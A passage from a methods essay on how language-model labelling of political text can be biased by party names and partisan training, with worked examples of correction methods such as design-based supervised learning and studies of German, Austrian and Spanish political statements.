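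The way the datasets are built may explain some of this. In one of the two tweet collections, every right-leaning statement is "against" its target, such as abortion, the feminist movement or Clinton, and every left-leaning statement is "for". A model that underuses the label "against" will therefore do worse on right-leaning tweets, even if it would underuse the label just as much for left-leaning attacks on Trump. In the other collection, each side has both supporters and opponents, because being against Trump counts as left-leaning and being against Clinton as right-leaning. This makes it a fairer test, since underusing one label affects both sides.

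The models are also old and made some basic mistakes. In one tweet, a user identified as "Prolife" and wrote that abortion would always be taking a life. Two of the five models whose answers Ng and colleagues print labelled the tweet as supporting legal abortion. Current models should make far fewer mistakes like that, so the reported size of the differences probably no longer applies.

### Whether opinion slant predicts coding error

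Experimental evidence suggests that training a model on partisan material can affect the errors it makes when it labels text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) made four versions of RoBERTa, an earlier-generation language model, by training it further on left-wing news, right-wing news, left-wing Reddit forums or right-wing Reddit forums. They then trained all four on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation, so that only the political material differed.

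The training shifted the model's opinions, though in most cases not by much. On a scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), the largest change came from the left-wing Reddit forums, which moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03. Overall performance at detecting hate speech barely changed, with all four versions scoring between 88% and 89% on one of the two datasets. However, the version trained on left-wing news was better than the one trained on right-wing news at detecting hate speech against Black people (89.9% versus 88.8%) and worse at detecting it against Christians (87.8% versus 89.6%). The left-leaning versions were also stricter with misinformation from right-wing outlets and more lenient with misinformation from left-wing ones, while the right-leaning versions did the opposite.

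This shows that political training material can cause unequal errors, but the differences in hate speech detection were only a point or two, and the opinions in the material may not have caused them. Training on a lot of right-wing Reddit text exposes a model to that community's slang and favourite targets as well as its views, and either could change what the model detects. Feng and colleagues also trained their models on thousands of labelled examples, whereas researchers today usually just give a model instructions.

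The slant of current models is hard to determine. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families effectively placed themselves in the political centre, but their answers to individual propositions put them on the libertarian left. A researcher who wanted to predict a model's coding errors from its slant would first have to decide which measure to trust.

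In a large study of American television news, *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score news segments of about 800 words from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Three trained research assistants rated 250 of the segments, and the model's scores correlated with their average rating at 0.92. Because other researchers had reported a liberal bias in GPT models, Dutta and colleagues repeated the test with Grok, which earlier work had described as conservative; Llama 4, described as leaning much like Grok; Gemini, described as closer to the centre; and DeepSeek, which didn't fit neatly on the American scale.

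The proprietary models GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini matched the human ratings more closely than the open models Llama and DeepSeek. The proprietary models each accounted for 82% to 84% of the variation in the ratings, while the open models accounted for about 75%. The gap did not follow the models' political leanings.

The models used the scale differently when they scored a larger set of 10,000 episodes. Compared with GPT-4o, Grok gave more extreme scores at both ends, Gemini's scores were closer to the middle, and Llama's were somewhat further to the left. At least in this study, a model's reported politics was a poor guide to how it would score. Llama and Grok are both reportedly conservative, and a conservative model might rate ordinary news as further left because it treats that news as liberal. This would fit Llama's scores, but Grok's would then have shifted left too, rather than towards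 both ends.

### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount, and it can rise when only one side's scores shift. Suppose that a conservative channel's segments have an average true score of 75 and a liberal channel's an average of 35, with a standard deviation of 12 within each channel. If a model adds random errors with a standard deviation of 8, its scores will have a correlation of 0.946 with the true scores. If the model also places every segment from the conservative channel five points too far to the right, the measured gap between the channels grows from 40 points to 45, and the correlation rises slightly, to 0.953.

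The correlation rises because most of the variation in scores comes from the distance between the channels, and the bias increases that distance. This will be common in political text, since parties and partisan channels tend to be far apart and a model can reach a high correlation largely by distinguishing left from right.

The television study contains a hint of unequal error of this kind. Besides the overall score, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4o mark whether each segment criticized, supported or blamed either party, and compared its labels with the majority view of the three raters. This is the share of such segments that the model found:

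| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of the party | 75% | 61% |
| Support for the party | 62% | 79% |
| Blame for the party | 82% | 76% |

In every row, the model found more of the content that helps Republicans than of that which helps Democrats. It missed 39% of the segments that criticized Republicans but only 25% of those that criticized Democrats. This could be slant, if a liberal-leaning model classifies liberal framing as neutral and so doesn't mark it. Or liberal channels may make their points less bluntly, which would make those points harder for any model to detect. With only 250 segments, some of the difference may also be chance. The same breakdown for Grok would help separate these explanations.

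The differences affect one of the study's main findings, that Fox News supports its own side far more often than MSNBC does. The study found support for Republican views in 70% of Fox segments and support for Democratic views in 39% of MSNBC segments. These labels came from a smaller program that Dutta and colleagues had trained to imitate GPT-4o, and its recall may differ from GPT-4o's. As a rough check, if the program, like GPT-4o, finds only 62% of the support for Democrats and all its MSNBC labels are correct, the true share for MSNBC would be about 64%. That is still below Fox's 70%, which leaves out the support for Republicans that the program missed. The finding probably holds, but the difference between the channels may be smaller than measured.

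## Correcting research results for labelling errors

Researchers can correct a model's totals without correcting every label. They have people code a random sample of the statements the model labelled, use the sample to estimate the error in the totals, and subtract that error. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a method called design-based supervised learning (DSL).

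The correction is necessary even when the model is accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only 40% of the time. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that even experienced researchers often underestimate how labelling errors carry over into later analyses.

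### How DSL works

First, the model labels every statement. The researcher then draws a random sample, recording each statement's chance of selection, and people code the sample. Next, the researcher uses the human labels to train a small statistical model that predicts what a human coder would say, based on the language model's label and other known facts such as the party or the year. The last step is to calculate an adjusted label for every statement:

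adjusted label = prediction + (R/π) × (human label − prediction)

The labels are numbers, for example 1 for hostile and 0 for harmless. R is 1 if the statement is in the sample and 0 if it isn't, and π is its chance of being sampled. The adjusted label is the prediction for any statement outside the sample. For a sampled statement, the formula multiplies the difference between the coder's label and the prediction by 1/π, because each sampled statement also represents others that nobody coded.

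Suppose one statement in five is sampled, and the prediction is the language model's own label. If the model labels a sampled statement hostile and the coder calls it harmless, the adjusted label is 1 + 5 × (0 − 1) = −4. If the model misses a hostile statement, the adjusted label is 0 + 5 × (1 − 0) = 5. Neither number makes sense as a label for a single statement. Adjusted labels are meaningful only as totals or averages, so a journalist can't use DSL to determine whether a particular remark was hostile.

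The corrected labels equal the human labels on average, however bad the predictions are, because π cancels. A statement enters the sample with probability π, and the formula multiplies its correction by 1/π, so the expected correction is exactly the human label minus the prediction. Adding this to the prediction gives the human label. A statement's own human label must not be used to train the model that predicts it, so Egami and colleagues split the data into five parts and predict the labels in each part from the human labels in the other four.

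The researcher must know π, the probability of selecting a statement for coding, for every statement, and it can never be zero. Drawing 100 statements at random from 10,000 gives each a π of 0.01. The researcher may sample a small party more heavily, as long as they record the different probabilities. Coding whichever speeches are easiest to find or leaving out a party would break the guarantee.

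### The two parties again

In the earlier example, parties A and B each made 1,000 statements, of which 20% were hostile, but the model labelled 22% of A's and 30% of B's as hostile. Suppose people now code a random sample of 200 of B's statements. In a typical sample, they find 40 hostile statements. The model labels 36 of these as hostile, along with 24 harmless ones, for a total of 60, or 30% of the sample instead of 20%. Each sampled statement represents five of B's statements, so the formula starts with the model's 300 hostile labels for the whole party, subtracts five for each of the 24 false positives and adds five for each of the four misses. That gives 300 − 120 + 20 = 200, or 20%.

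The same procedure lowers A's figure by two points, also to 20%, and the false gap between the parties disappears. However, the 95% confidence interval for the gap widens to about six points either side of zero. The uncorrected interval, which ran from 4 to 12 points, was narrower only because it did not account for the model's errors.

B's corrected share has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Using only the 200 human labels would also give 20%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. Both standard errors would be about a tenth smaller if they accounted for the sample covering a fifth of B's statements. The correction has removed the bias, but a mediocre model adds little precision. With a worse model that found 70% of hostile statements and wrongly flagged 25% of harmless ones, the standard error would be 3.5 points, and the researcher would do better to use the human labels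 alone.

In the sample, coders agreed with 36 of the model's 60 hostile labels and found four hostile statements among the 140 that the model had labelled harmless. The trained prediction is therefore 0.60 for the first group and 0.03 for the second, which is closer to the human labels than the model's original 1 and 0. Using these predictions in the formula lowers the standard error to about 2.1 points, which would take about 350 labels if the estimate relied on human labels alone.

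### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a closely related method. To estimate a share, it takes the average of the model's labels and adds the average difference between human and model labels in the coded sample. For party B that is 30% minus 10 points, the same calculation as the simple version above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out a variant with an adjustable weight, λ:

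estimate = λ × average model label + average of (human label − λ × model label)

The first average covers the uncoded statements and the second covers the coded ones. With a λ of 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with a λ of 1, it gives the model's predictions full weight. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. For party B, the best λ gives the same 2.1 points as the trained predictions.

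*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four text collections, with labels from four models. On average, both gave results closer to those from coding everything by hand than a small set of human labels did. DSL usually came closest, but on a collection of misinformation it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the human labels alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

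Egami and colleagues tested DSL on bills from the US Congress, asking how a sponsor's party, chamber and ideology relate to whether a bill is about the economy. GPT-3's labels were only 68% accurate, but the typical error with DSL was 14% smaller than with human labels alone. When GPT-3 was given five examples, the improvement rose to 31%. They also estimated how common a label was in various collections of about 500 texts, of which people had coded 100. These are three of the results, with the typical error in percentage points:

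| Task | Model's accuracy | Model labels only | Human labels only | DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

On the emotion task, the uncorrected labels came closest because the model's errors largely cancelled out, but their 95% confidence intervals still contained the true value only 67% of the time. A researcher also can't tell whether a project resembles the emotion task or the toxicity task without having people code some of the texts.

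Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, argue that labelling errors rarely overturn a conclusion, because they generally make an association look weaker than it is. They recommend a simpler correction based on the model's two error rates, which still requires a sample of reliable labels. This correction can fail or exaggerate an effect when errors depend on the true label. This happened with social media posts, where GPT models missed more than a third of the offensive ones and wrongly flagged about 15% of the rest. The correction also assumes that errors are unrelated to whatever is being compared. Unequal error between parties violates that assumption, so DSL is safer for comparing parties.

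### Migration in the German parliament

Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues used DSL in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*. They collected about 63,000 passages from 1867 to 2025, each built around a sentence with a word such as "refugees" or "foreigners". The four main labels were "solidarity" (willingness to share resources with migrants), "anti-solidarity" (restriction or exclusion), "mixed" and "none". Finer labels recorded the speaker's grounds, such as migrants' needs or their economic contribution.

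Trained student assistants coded 2,184 of the passages. In the wider project, which also covered speeches about women, human coding of about 3,500 passages cost over €29,000. GPT-4 labelled a third of the migration passages for about €500.

The models didn't see the speaker's party. On the first test set, GPT-5 reached an average F1 score of 0.71 on the four main labels, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model, reached 0.70. Human coders scored 0.78 when Kostikova and colleagues compared each coder with the consensus of the others. On the ten finer labels, GPT-5 scored 0.50, and gpt-oss-120B and the human coders both scored 0.48. In older debates, from the 1860s to the 1950s, GPT-5 and the human coders both scored 0.58 on the main labels.

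These scores were close to human agreement, but the models still made systematic errors, mainly using "none" too often. Combining models didn't solve the problem. Kostikova and colleagues had three open models (gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5) vote on each label, and when the majority was wrong, all three models were wrong two thirds of the time.

The test of DSL hid about four fifths of the human labels and used the rest to correct the three models' combined labels. It then compared the share of each label in each decade with the share in the full set of human labels. The test ran 300 times with different samples. With the correction, the typical error fell from 7.7 to 4.2 percentage points for the main labels and from 8.6 to 4.0 for the finer ones.

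The correction was less stable for rare labels. Anti-solidarity that rejects migrants' cultural differences made up only 0.5% of the human-coded material, and in decades where it occurred, the random samples missed it 47% of the time. DSL still reduced the average error for this label, but the results varied widely between samples. For "mixed", which the models had already tracked fairly well, DSL increased the error from 2.4 to 2.9 points. In the full analysis, the Communist Party's estimated total of "mixed" statements for 1949–1957 was −1.14. The total can be negative because individual adjusted labels can be negative, and a negative total indicates that the true number is too small for the method to measure.

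### Which parties the models misread

Kostikova and colleagues also compared the models' labels with the human labels for each party, using passages from 1990 onwards. The figures below show how many percentage points each model's labels raised or lowered a party's share of anti-solidarity statements, compared with the human labels.

| Party | Coded passages | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120B | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
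|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 109 | +1.8 | +6.4 | +14.7 | +24.8 |
| Greens | 142 | 0.0 | +1.4 | +9.2 | +18.3 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 199 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −1.0 | +4.0 |
| FDP (liberal) | 82 | +2.4 | +3.7 | 0.0 | +15.9 |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 322 | +2.2 | −1.2 | −12.4 | −1.9 |
| AfD (far right) | 121 | +8.3 | −7.4 | −6.6 | +1.7 |

Labels from Qwen and Llama made the Left and the Greens look far more hostile to migrants than they were, and Qwen's labels did the same to the FDP. Llama's labels also made the CDU/CSU look less hostile than it was, so using them to compare the CDU/CSU with the Greens would understate the difference by about 22 points. GPT-5's errors were much more even across parties, but it overstated the AfD's share by eight points, while Llama and gpt-oss-120B understated it.

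Most of the errors on the Left and the Greens occurred because the models mistook views that speakers were attacking for the speakers' own. This explained 24 of the 27 passages by the Left that Qwen wrongly labelled anti-solidarity, and 23 of the 27 by the Greens. In one passage, a speaker mocked the AfD's outrage at child benefit for foreigners' children in Poland and Romania, ending with "What an injustice!" The model gpt-oss-120B took the sarcasm literally. Parties that often quote anti-migrant rhetoric to criticize it are the most likely to be mislabelled in this way. A left-wing slant is an unlikely explanation, since the errors make left-wing parties look worse by their own standards.

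DSL changed the party figures considerably. These are the shares of anti-solidarity statements in all passages from 2009 to 2025, according to the three open models:

| Party | Before correction | After DSL |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 12.6% | 2.1% |
| Greens | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| SPD | 6.5% | 2.4% |
| FDP | 13.9% | 6.8% |
| CDU/CSU | 20.8% | 27.1% |
| AfD | 77.6% | 83.2% |

The uncorrected labels had made the parties look too similar, and correcting them widens the gap between the CDU/CSU and the Greens from 11.5 points to 25.7. When Kostikova and colleagues left out Qwen or used only gpt-oss-120B, the corrected figures for the Left, the Greens and the FDP changed by less than a point, so the results don't depend much on which of these models supplied the labels. However, every version used the same human-coded passages, so any errors in those passages would affect them all.

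For parliament as a whole, the corrected share of solidarity fell from 67% in 2015 to 34% in 2025, while anti-solidarity rose from 16% to 39%. A manual check of the models' labels since 2015 found that 11.3% of the anti-solidarity labels were clearly wrong. As a cautious test, cutting the corrected anti-solidarity share by that proportion still leaves it slightly ahead in 2025, at 35% against 34%. The rise in anti-solidarity since 2015 is therefore well supported, but it is much less certain which of the two was more common in 2025.

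### Thin samples and biased coders

A correction for one party needs enough human labels from that party. People had coded only 543 of the 19,759 passages from 2009 to 2025 with a known party, and Kostikova and colleagues had sampled by decade, not by party. Only three of the 142 human-coded passages by Greens since 1990 were anti-solidarity, so the true share could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%, even if the 142 are a random sample. This range is narrow enough to reject Qwen's figure of 20%, but too wide to tell whether the Greens' share is nearer 1% or 4%.

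The same problem would arise in the two-party example if party B had only ten statements in the human-coded sample. The standard error of its corrected share would be about 11 points, too large to detect the model's ten-point error. Borrowing human labels from party A wouldn't help, because the model overstates A's share by two points and B's by ten. Subtracting the average of six points from both would give 16% and 24%, leaving the false eight-point gap unchanged. A better solution is to sample small parties more heavily from the start, which DSL allows.

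Labelling more statements by hand will not correct a bias in the human labels, because DSL treats those labels as the truth. If coders' politics lead them to label 25% of B's statements hostile when the codebook supports only 20%, the corrected figure will approach 25% as the sample grows.

In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) propose a second round of correction. An expert reviews a random part of the human-coded sample. The researcher uses the expert's decisions to correct the human labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. The expert can concentrate on statements where coders disagreed but must also review some where they agreed, because coders can make the same mistake. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia discussions, the typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than with DSL based on the expert's labels alone. Because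 the method treats the expert's judgment as correct, an expert who shares the coders' politics would leave their bias in place.

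## Whether the speaker's party should affect the label

DSL and similar corrections treat human labels as the truth, so they go wrong if the coders label a party's reputation instead of its words. Researchers try to prevent this through blind coding, which means removing the party's name before a person or a model labels the text. The argument for blind coding has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A neutral coder gives the same words the same label.
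2. The name of the speaker's party is not part of the words.
3. Therefore, a coder whose labels change with the party's name is biased.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers discuss a sentence that poses a problem for this argument: "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." If a label describes the sentence, the first premise holds. "Take care of" can mean looking after people or dealing with a problem, and the rest of the sentence doesn't show which is meant, so the correct label is "neutral or unclear" whoever says it. But if a label describes the speaker's message, the premise fails, because most Austrian listeners would probably hear an offer of help from a Green politician and a promise of fewer immigrants from a far-right one. The instructions in the Austrian experiment asked whether "this statement" conveys a positive or a negative stance, which could refer to either the sentence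 or the message.

The second premise is true when the name appears beside the text, as it does in a parliamentary transcript, but not when politicians name their own party, as the Austrian Greens did in the manifesto sentence that begins "Wir Grüne". It also fails when the party is the target. Deleting the name from "The Freedom Party's asylum policy is a disgrace" removes what the sentence is about. The word "we" in the sentence about immigrants also refers to the speaker's side, so a coder who doesn't know the party doesn't know who is promising to act.

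A label that changes with the speaker's party is clear evidence of bias only when the statement's wording is enough to determine the label. "We want fewer immigrants" is negative about immigration whoever says it, so a coder who labels it differently for different parties has made a mistake. When the wording is ambiguous, a label that changes with the party shows that the coder used information from outside the text. Whether that is bias depends on what the researcher wanted to measure.

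### How much a party name changes the label

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer designed their Austrian experiment to measure this effect in people. They took 200 statements on immigration and integration from manifestos published between 1986 and 2013 and removed party names and references to neighbouring sentences. They then randomly added the name of the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ), the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) or the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ), or left the statement without a name. One coder might read "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" while another read the same sentence with "Social Democrats" in place of "Greens".

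Each of the ten coders labelled all 200 statements. The Greens' name multiplied the odds of a more positive label by about 2.6, and the FPÖ's name cut them by about half. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect. But with only about 400 labels for each version, the experiment can't rule out that a centrist name raised the odds by up to half or lowered them by up to a third.

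Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model could label all 200 statements in all five versions, four with different party names and one without a name. A person would notice the repetition, but a model starts each new session with no memory of the last. Ten runs per model produced 40,000 labels in total. The table shows how the names changed the probability of each label, in percentage points, compared with the version without a name.

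| Party name | Positive | Neutral or unclear | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| SPÖ | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| FPÖ | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The ÖVP's name made the labels slightly more negative, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis compared different versions of the same statement. GPT-3.5 didn't show the effect at all. So the evidence that a centrist party's name affects the labels is stronger for the SPÖ than for the ÖVP.

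These shifts are large enough to change a study's findings. If a party's score is its share of positive statements minus its share of negative ones, attaching the Greens' name raises the score by about 25 points and attaching the FPÖ's name lowers it by about 33. The same manifesto would therefore score about 58 points higher if it were attributed to the Greens rather than the FPÖ.

The models also responded to the names more uniformly than people did. When the SPÖ's name appeared, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative, while human coders changed similar shares in each direction. When the FPÖ's name was added to a statement that already seemed negative, the models labeled it negative nearly 100% of the time, compared with 80% for people. GPT-4o agreed with the human coders more on statements carrying the SPÖ's name (an alpha of 0.68) than on those carrying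 the FPÖ's (0.37).

Vallejo Vera and Driggers tried a prompt that told the models to disregard the party, and two others that asked them to answer as an average citizen or as a citizen with little information. Party names still affected the labels under all three prompts, and those of the Greens and the SPÖ raised the share of positive labels even more than under the original prompt. Researchers who want a model to ignore the party should therefore delete its name.

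The effect depended on the subject. Vallejo Vera and Driggers added the same party names to 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them on less divisive issues. The models labelled these statements similarly whichever of the four parties was named, although adding any party name made GPT-3.5's labels more negative and GPT-4o's less negative. This fits the idea that models use a party's name when they have learned to associate that party with a particular position.

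Because the party names were assigned at random, most were false. The experiment shows that a name can change a label, but not whether the real party's name would have made the labels better or worse. Outside the experiment, a coder who trusts party names would usually be right about the speaker's party, because politicians rarely speak under another party's name.

### Tests with newer models

The four models in the Austrian test date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models also respond to the name of a source, but most of the later tests asked them to judge a text rather than label its stance.

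In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model rate their agreement with 4,800 short texts on 24 topics. Each text appeared under ten conditions, including no source, "a person", "a person from China" and the name of a language model, which produced 192,000 ratings in total. Without a source, the models' average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the texts to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics.

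DeepSeek Reasoner gave a text arguing for Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's position. Grok 2's score for a text in favour of universal public healthcare likewise fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American. These are extreme cases, but they support Germani and Spitale's explanation that the models judge a text by the views they expect its source to hold.

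The sources in that study were nationalities and models, so it is only indirect evidence about parties. It also points to a different kind of error from the Austrian test, where a name shifted the label towards the party's usual position, making parties look more like their reputations. In Germani and Spitale's examples, the rating fell because the text departed from the expected position, which penalizes speakers who break with their own side.

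*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes a similar effect in models released that year. In a preregistered test, models rated the strength of six political arguments attributed to different sources. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.64 out of 1 when it came from the College Republicans, a student organization, and 0.36 when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group. On a civil-rights argument, the two sources scored almost the same, at 0.72 and 0.74. A general preference for Republicans would have raised the College Republicans' scores on both arguments, so the effect depended on the combination of source and content. The test had no version without a source, so it can't show whether one source raised the score or the other lowered it.

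Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also showed effects of this kind in Loi's test, but GPT-4o stayed below the study's threshold for a notable effect on every pair of sources. Party names had strongly affected GPT-4o's responses to the Austrian statements, so a model that passes one such test may still fail another.

Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, collected 1,075 posts by three Spanish party leaders: Pedro Sánchez of the Socialists (PSOE), Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the centre-right People's Party (PP) and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right Vox. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model from 2025, play hundreds of fictional citizens with different values and react to the posts. They showed each post without an author and under each of the three names. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), adding Sánchez's or Feijóo's name lowered average support by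 0.10, and adding Abascal's lowered it by 0.19.

The average hides opposite reactions. When the model played left-leaning citizens, Abascal's name lowered the score by 0.29 and Sánchez's lowered it by 0.05. When it played right-leaning citizens, the drops were 0.07 and 0.13. Because Yeste and colleagues asked the model to react as a particular kind of citizen, a partisan response isn't necessarily an error. But the results show that a recent model still connects leaders' names with political sides, even when the prompt doesn't state the citizen's ideology.

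None of this shows how current models would label the Austrian statements. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) comes closest to showing a labelling error. The researchers wrote sentences whose wording determines the label, such as "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties", and replaced X with the names of 984 politicians. Across 16 open models, right-wing and far-right names made the results more negative, while centrist and left-wing names made them more positive. The effect was stronger in larger models.

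Any such shift is an error by the first premise, since the right label is the same for every name. The average gap between the two political groups was less than a tenth of the typical variation between names on the same sentence, although some individuals stood out, Donald Trump most of all. The scores compare names with one another, so they don't show how many final labels were wrong. The politician was the target of the sentence, not its author, so the usual blind coding, which hides only the speaker, wouldn't have removed the effect.

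### The case for showing the party

The strongest objection to blind coding is that it can make labels less valid, meaning they capture less of what the researcher wants to know. A person who hears the sentence about immigrants on television knows who is speaking and interprets it accordingly. A blind coder lacks that information and must choose "unclear." Vallejo Vera and Driggers partly agree, writing that party names can improve labels as long as the model's information about the parties is correct.

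Loi generalizes the objection, arguing that ignoring the source is itself a choice about what counts as evidence, even though it may look like the neutral default. When readers can't check a claim, it matters who is making it and what they stand to lose by doing so. A conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax provides different evidence from an environmental group that makes the same argument, because the institute is going against its expected position.

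But Loi doesn't think current models use this information well. In an earlier exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt at 0.65 without a name and at 0.60 under Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, because the argument didn't fit her party's usual position. The model also rated an argument for reforming the limit at 0.65 without a name, but raised it to 0.75 under Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his apparent change of mind made the case more credible. Loi argues that models should judge whether a source would really say something separately from how good the argument is.

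In the German parliament's debates on migration, the passages apparently contained enough clues for a better model to recognize sarcasm without being told the speaker's party. Models that weren't given the party often mistook views that Green and Left speakers were mocking for the speakers' own, and knowing that a speaker was a Green might have helped a model recognize the sarcasm. But GPT-5, which wasn't given the party either, largely avoided the errors that Qwen made on these two parties.

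### Circular findings

The best answer to the objection is that labels based on a party's reputation can't serve as evidence about the party's position. Suppose parties A and B publish the same 100 statements on immigration, of which 30 are clearly positive, 30 are clearly negative, and 40 are ambiguous. A model that sees the party's name labels 30 of A's ambiguous statements positive but only 10 of B's, and labels the rest negative. If it labels the clear statements correctly, it finds 60 positive statements from A and 40 from B, even though the two parties said the same things.

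| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear statements labelled positive | 30 | 30 |
| Ambiguous statements labelled positive | 30 | 10 |
| Total positive | 60% | 40% |

The researcher reports that party A is 20 points more favourable to immigration than party B, although the two texts are identical. The whole difference comes from the model's prior associations with the parties. Using the result to confirm that A is the more pro-immigration party would therefore be circular.

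A defender of party-informed coding could reply that the beliefs may be true. Suppose A means 30 of its 40 ambiguous statements in a positive sense, and B only 10. The true shares are then 60% and 40%, and a coder who ignores the party will miss the difference. The table compares three ways to label the ambiguous statements, assuming that the coder labels all the clear ones correctly and can judge the others only by the party's reputation.

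| Rule for the ambiguous statements | A positive | B positive | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label half positive, at random | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Label 75% of A's and 25% of B's positive, at random | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| Always choose the party's more likely meaning | 70% | 30% | 90% |

The objection is right that knowing the party makes individual labels more accurate. But the rule with the most correct labels produces a gap of 40 points, twice the true gap. GPT-4o showed a milder form of this tendency in the Austrian test. It kept most of its neutral labels when the SPÖ's name appeared, but all the ones it changed moved toward the party's reputation. The middle rule gets the totals right only because someone built the right answer into it, and the labels would look just as convincing if the parties' reputations were wrong.

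A fourth option is to label the ambiguous statements "unclear". Both parties then have 30% positive, 30% negative and 40% unclear statements. This correctly describes what the parties published and shows the researcher how much of the text would require a guess, although it doesn't reveal what the parties mean.

Party-informed labels also make it harder to notice when a party changes. Suppose B replaces 20 of its clear negative statements with ambiguous ones, leaving 30 clear positive, 10 clear negative and 60 ambiguous statements. With "unclear" as an option, its score rises from 0 to +20. A model that still labels three quarters of B's ambiguous statements negative produces 45 positive and 55 negative labels, so the score rises only from −20 to −10. A researcher would want to investigate whether B softened its position or only its language, but half the change is missing from the data.

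A model's information about the parties can also be out of date. Yeste and colleagues compared their fictional citizens with 48 monthly Spanish opinion surveys. Right-leaning citizens played by the model responded best to Feijóo's name, then to Abascal's and then to Sánchez's. Right-leaning respondents ranked the leaders in the same order in every survey until December 2024, but in only 4 of the 20 since then, as Abascal caught up with Feijóo. The model's training data end in June 2024. The cutoff may not have caused the mismatch, but the model couldn't have learned about the later shift from its training data.

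Associations between topics and ideology carry the same risk. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that models without extra training on human labels treated a news article's tone towards certain topics as a stronger sign of its ideology than human coders did. This shortcut may stop working when parties that were divided over a topic move closer together on it.

Human coders can make the argument circular too. If they see party names, a correction such as DSL will pull the model's labels towards the coders' expectations. Their labels are also an unfair test of a model that doesn't see party names, because the model's "unclear" will count as an error whenever the coders used the party's name to resolve an ambiguous statement. Researchers should therefore give people and models the same information when comparing them.

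### Which research questions call for blind coding

Blind coding is the right choice when the party is a variable in the analysis, such as when a researcher compares parties' positions, tracks a party over time or tests whether far-right parties use more hostile language. A label that depends on the party's name creates part of the relationship the researcher is trying to measure. The codebook should also allow "unclear" as a label, since a blind coder who has to choose a side will still guess.

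If a study measures how the public understood a statement, coders should know who was speaking, because the audience knew. The experiment by van der Velden and colleagues suggests that coders should also resemble the audience, because political knowledge affects how people read vague statements. Historians studying what a politician meant in a particular speech can also use everything they know about the speaker, as long as they don't then count their readings as independent evidence about the party.

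Researchers can often give coders context without naming the party. If the sentence about "the situation with the immigrants" comes just before "They need housing before winter", the speech itself resolves the ambiguity, and the coder doesn't have to rely on the party's reputation. Statements in the Austrian experiment were unusually hard to interpret because coders saw them in isolation. Showing coders the whole paragraph with the party's name removed answers much of the objection to blind coding without making the argument circular.

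The coder needs to know when a statement targets a party. Replacing each party's name with a neutral label such as "Party X" preserves the structure of the sentence. But "Party X has betrayed its voters" differs in an important way from "Our party has betrayed its voters", so the replacement also has to show whether speakers are talking about their own side.

A researcher who is unsure whether to include speakers' names can label the statements with and without them, or with the names exchanged (a swap test), and report how many labels change. If the main finding holds without names, the choice matters little. If it appears only when names are included, it may reflect the model's associations with the speakers.

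### Clues that remain without the name

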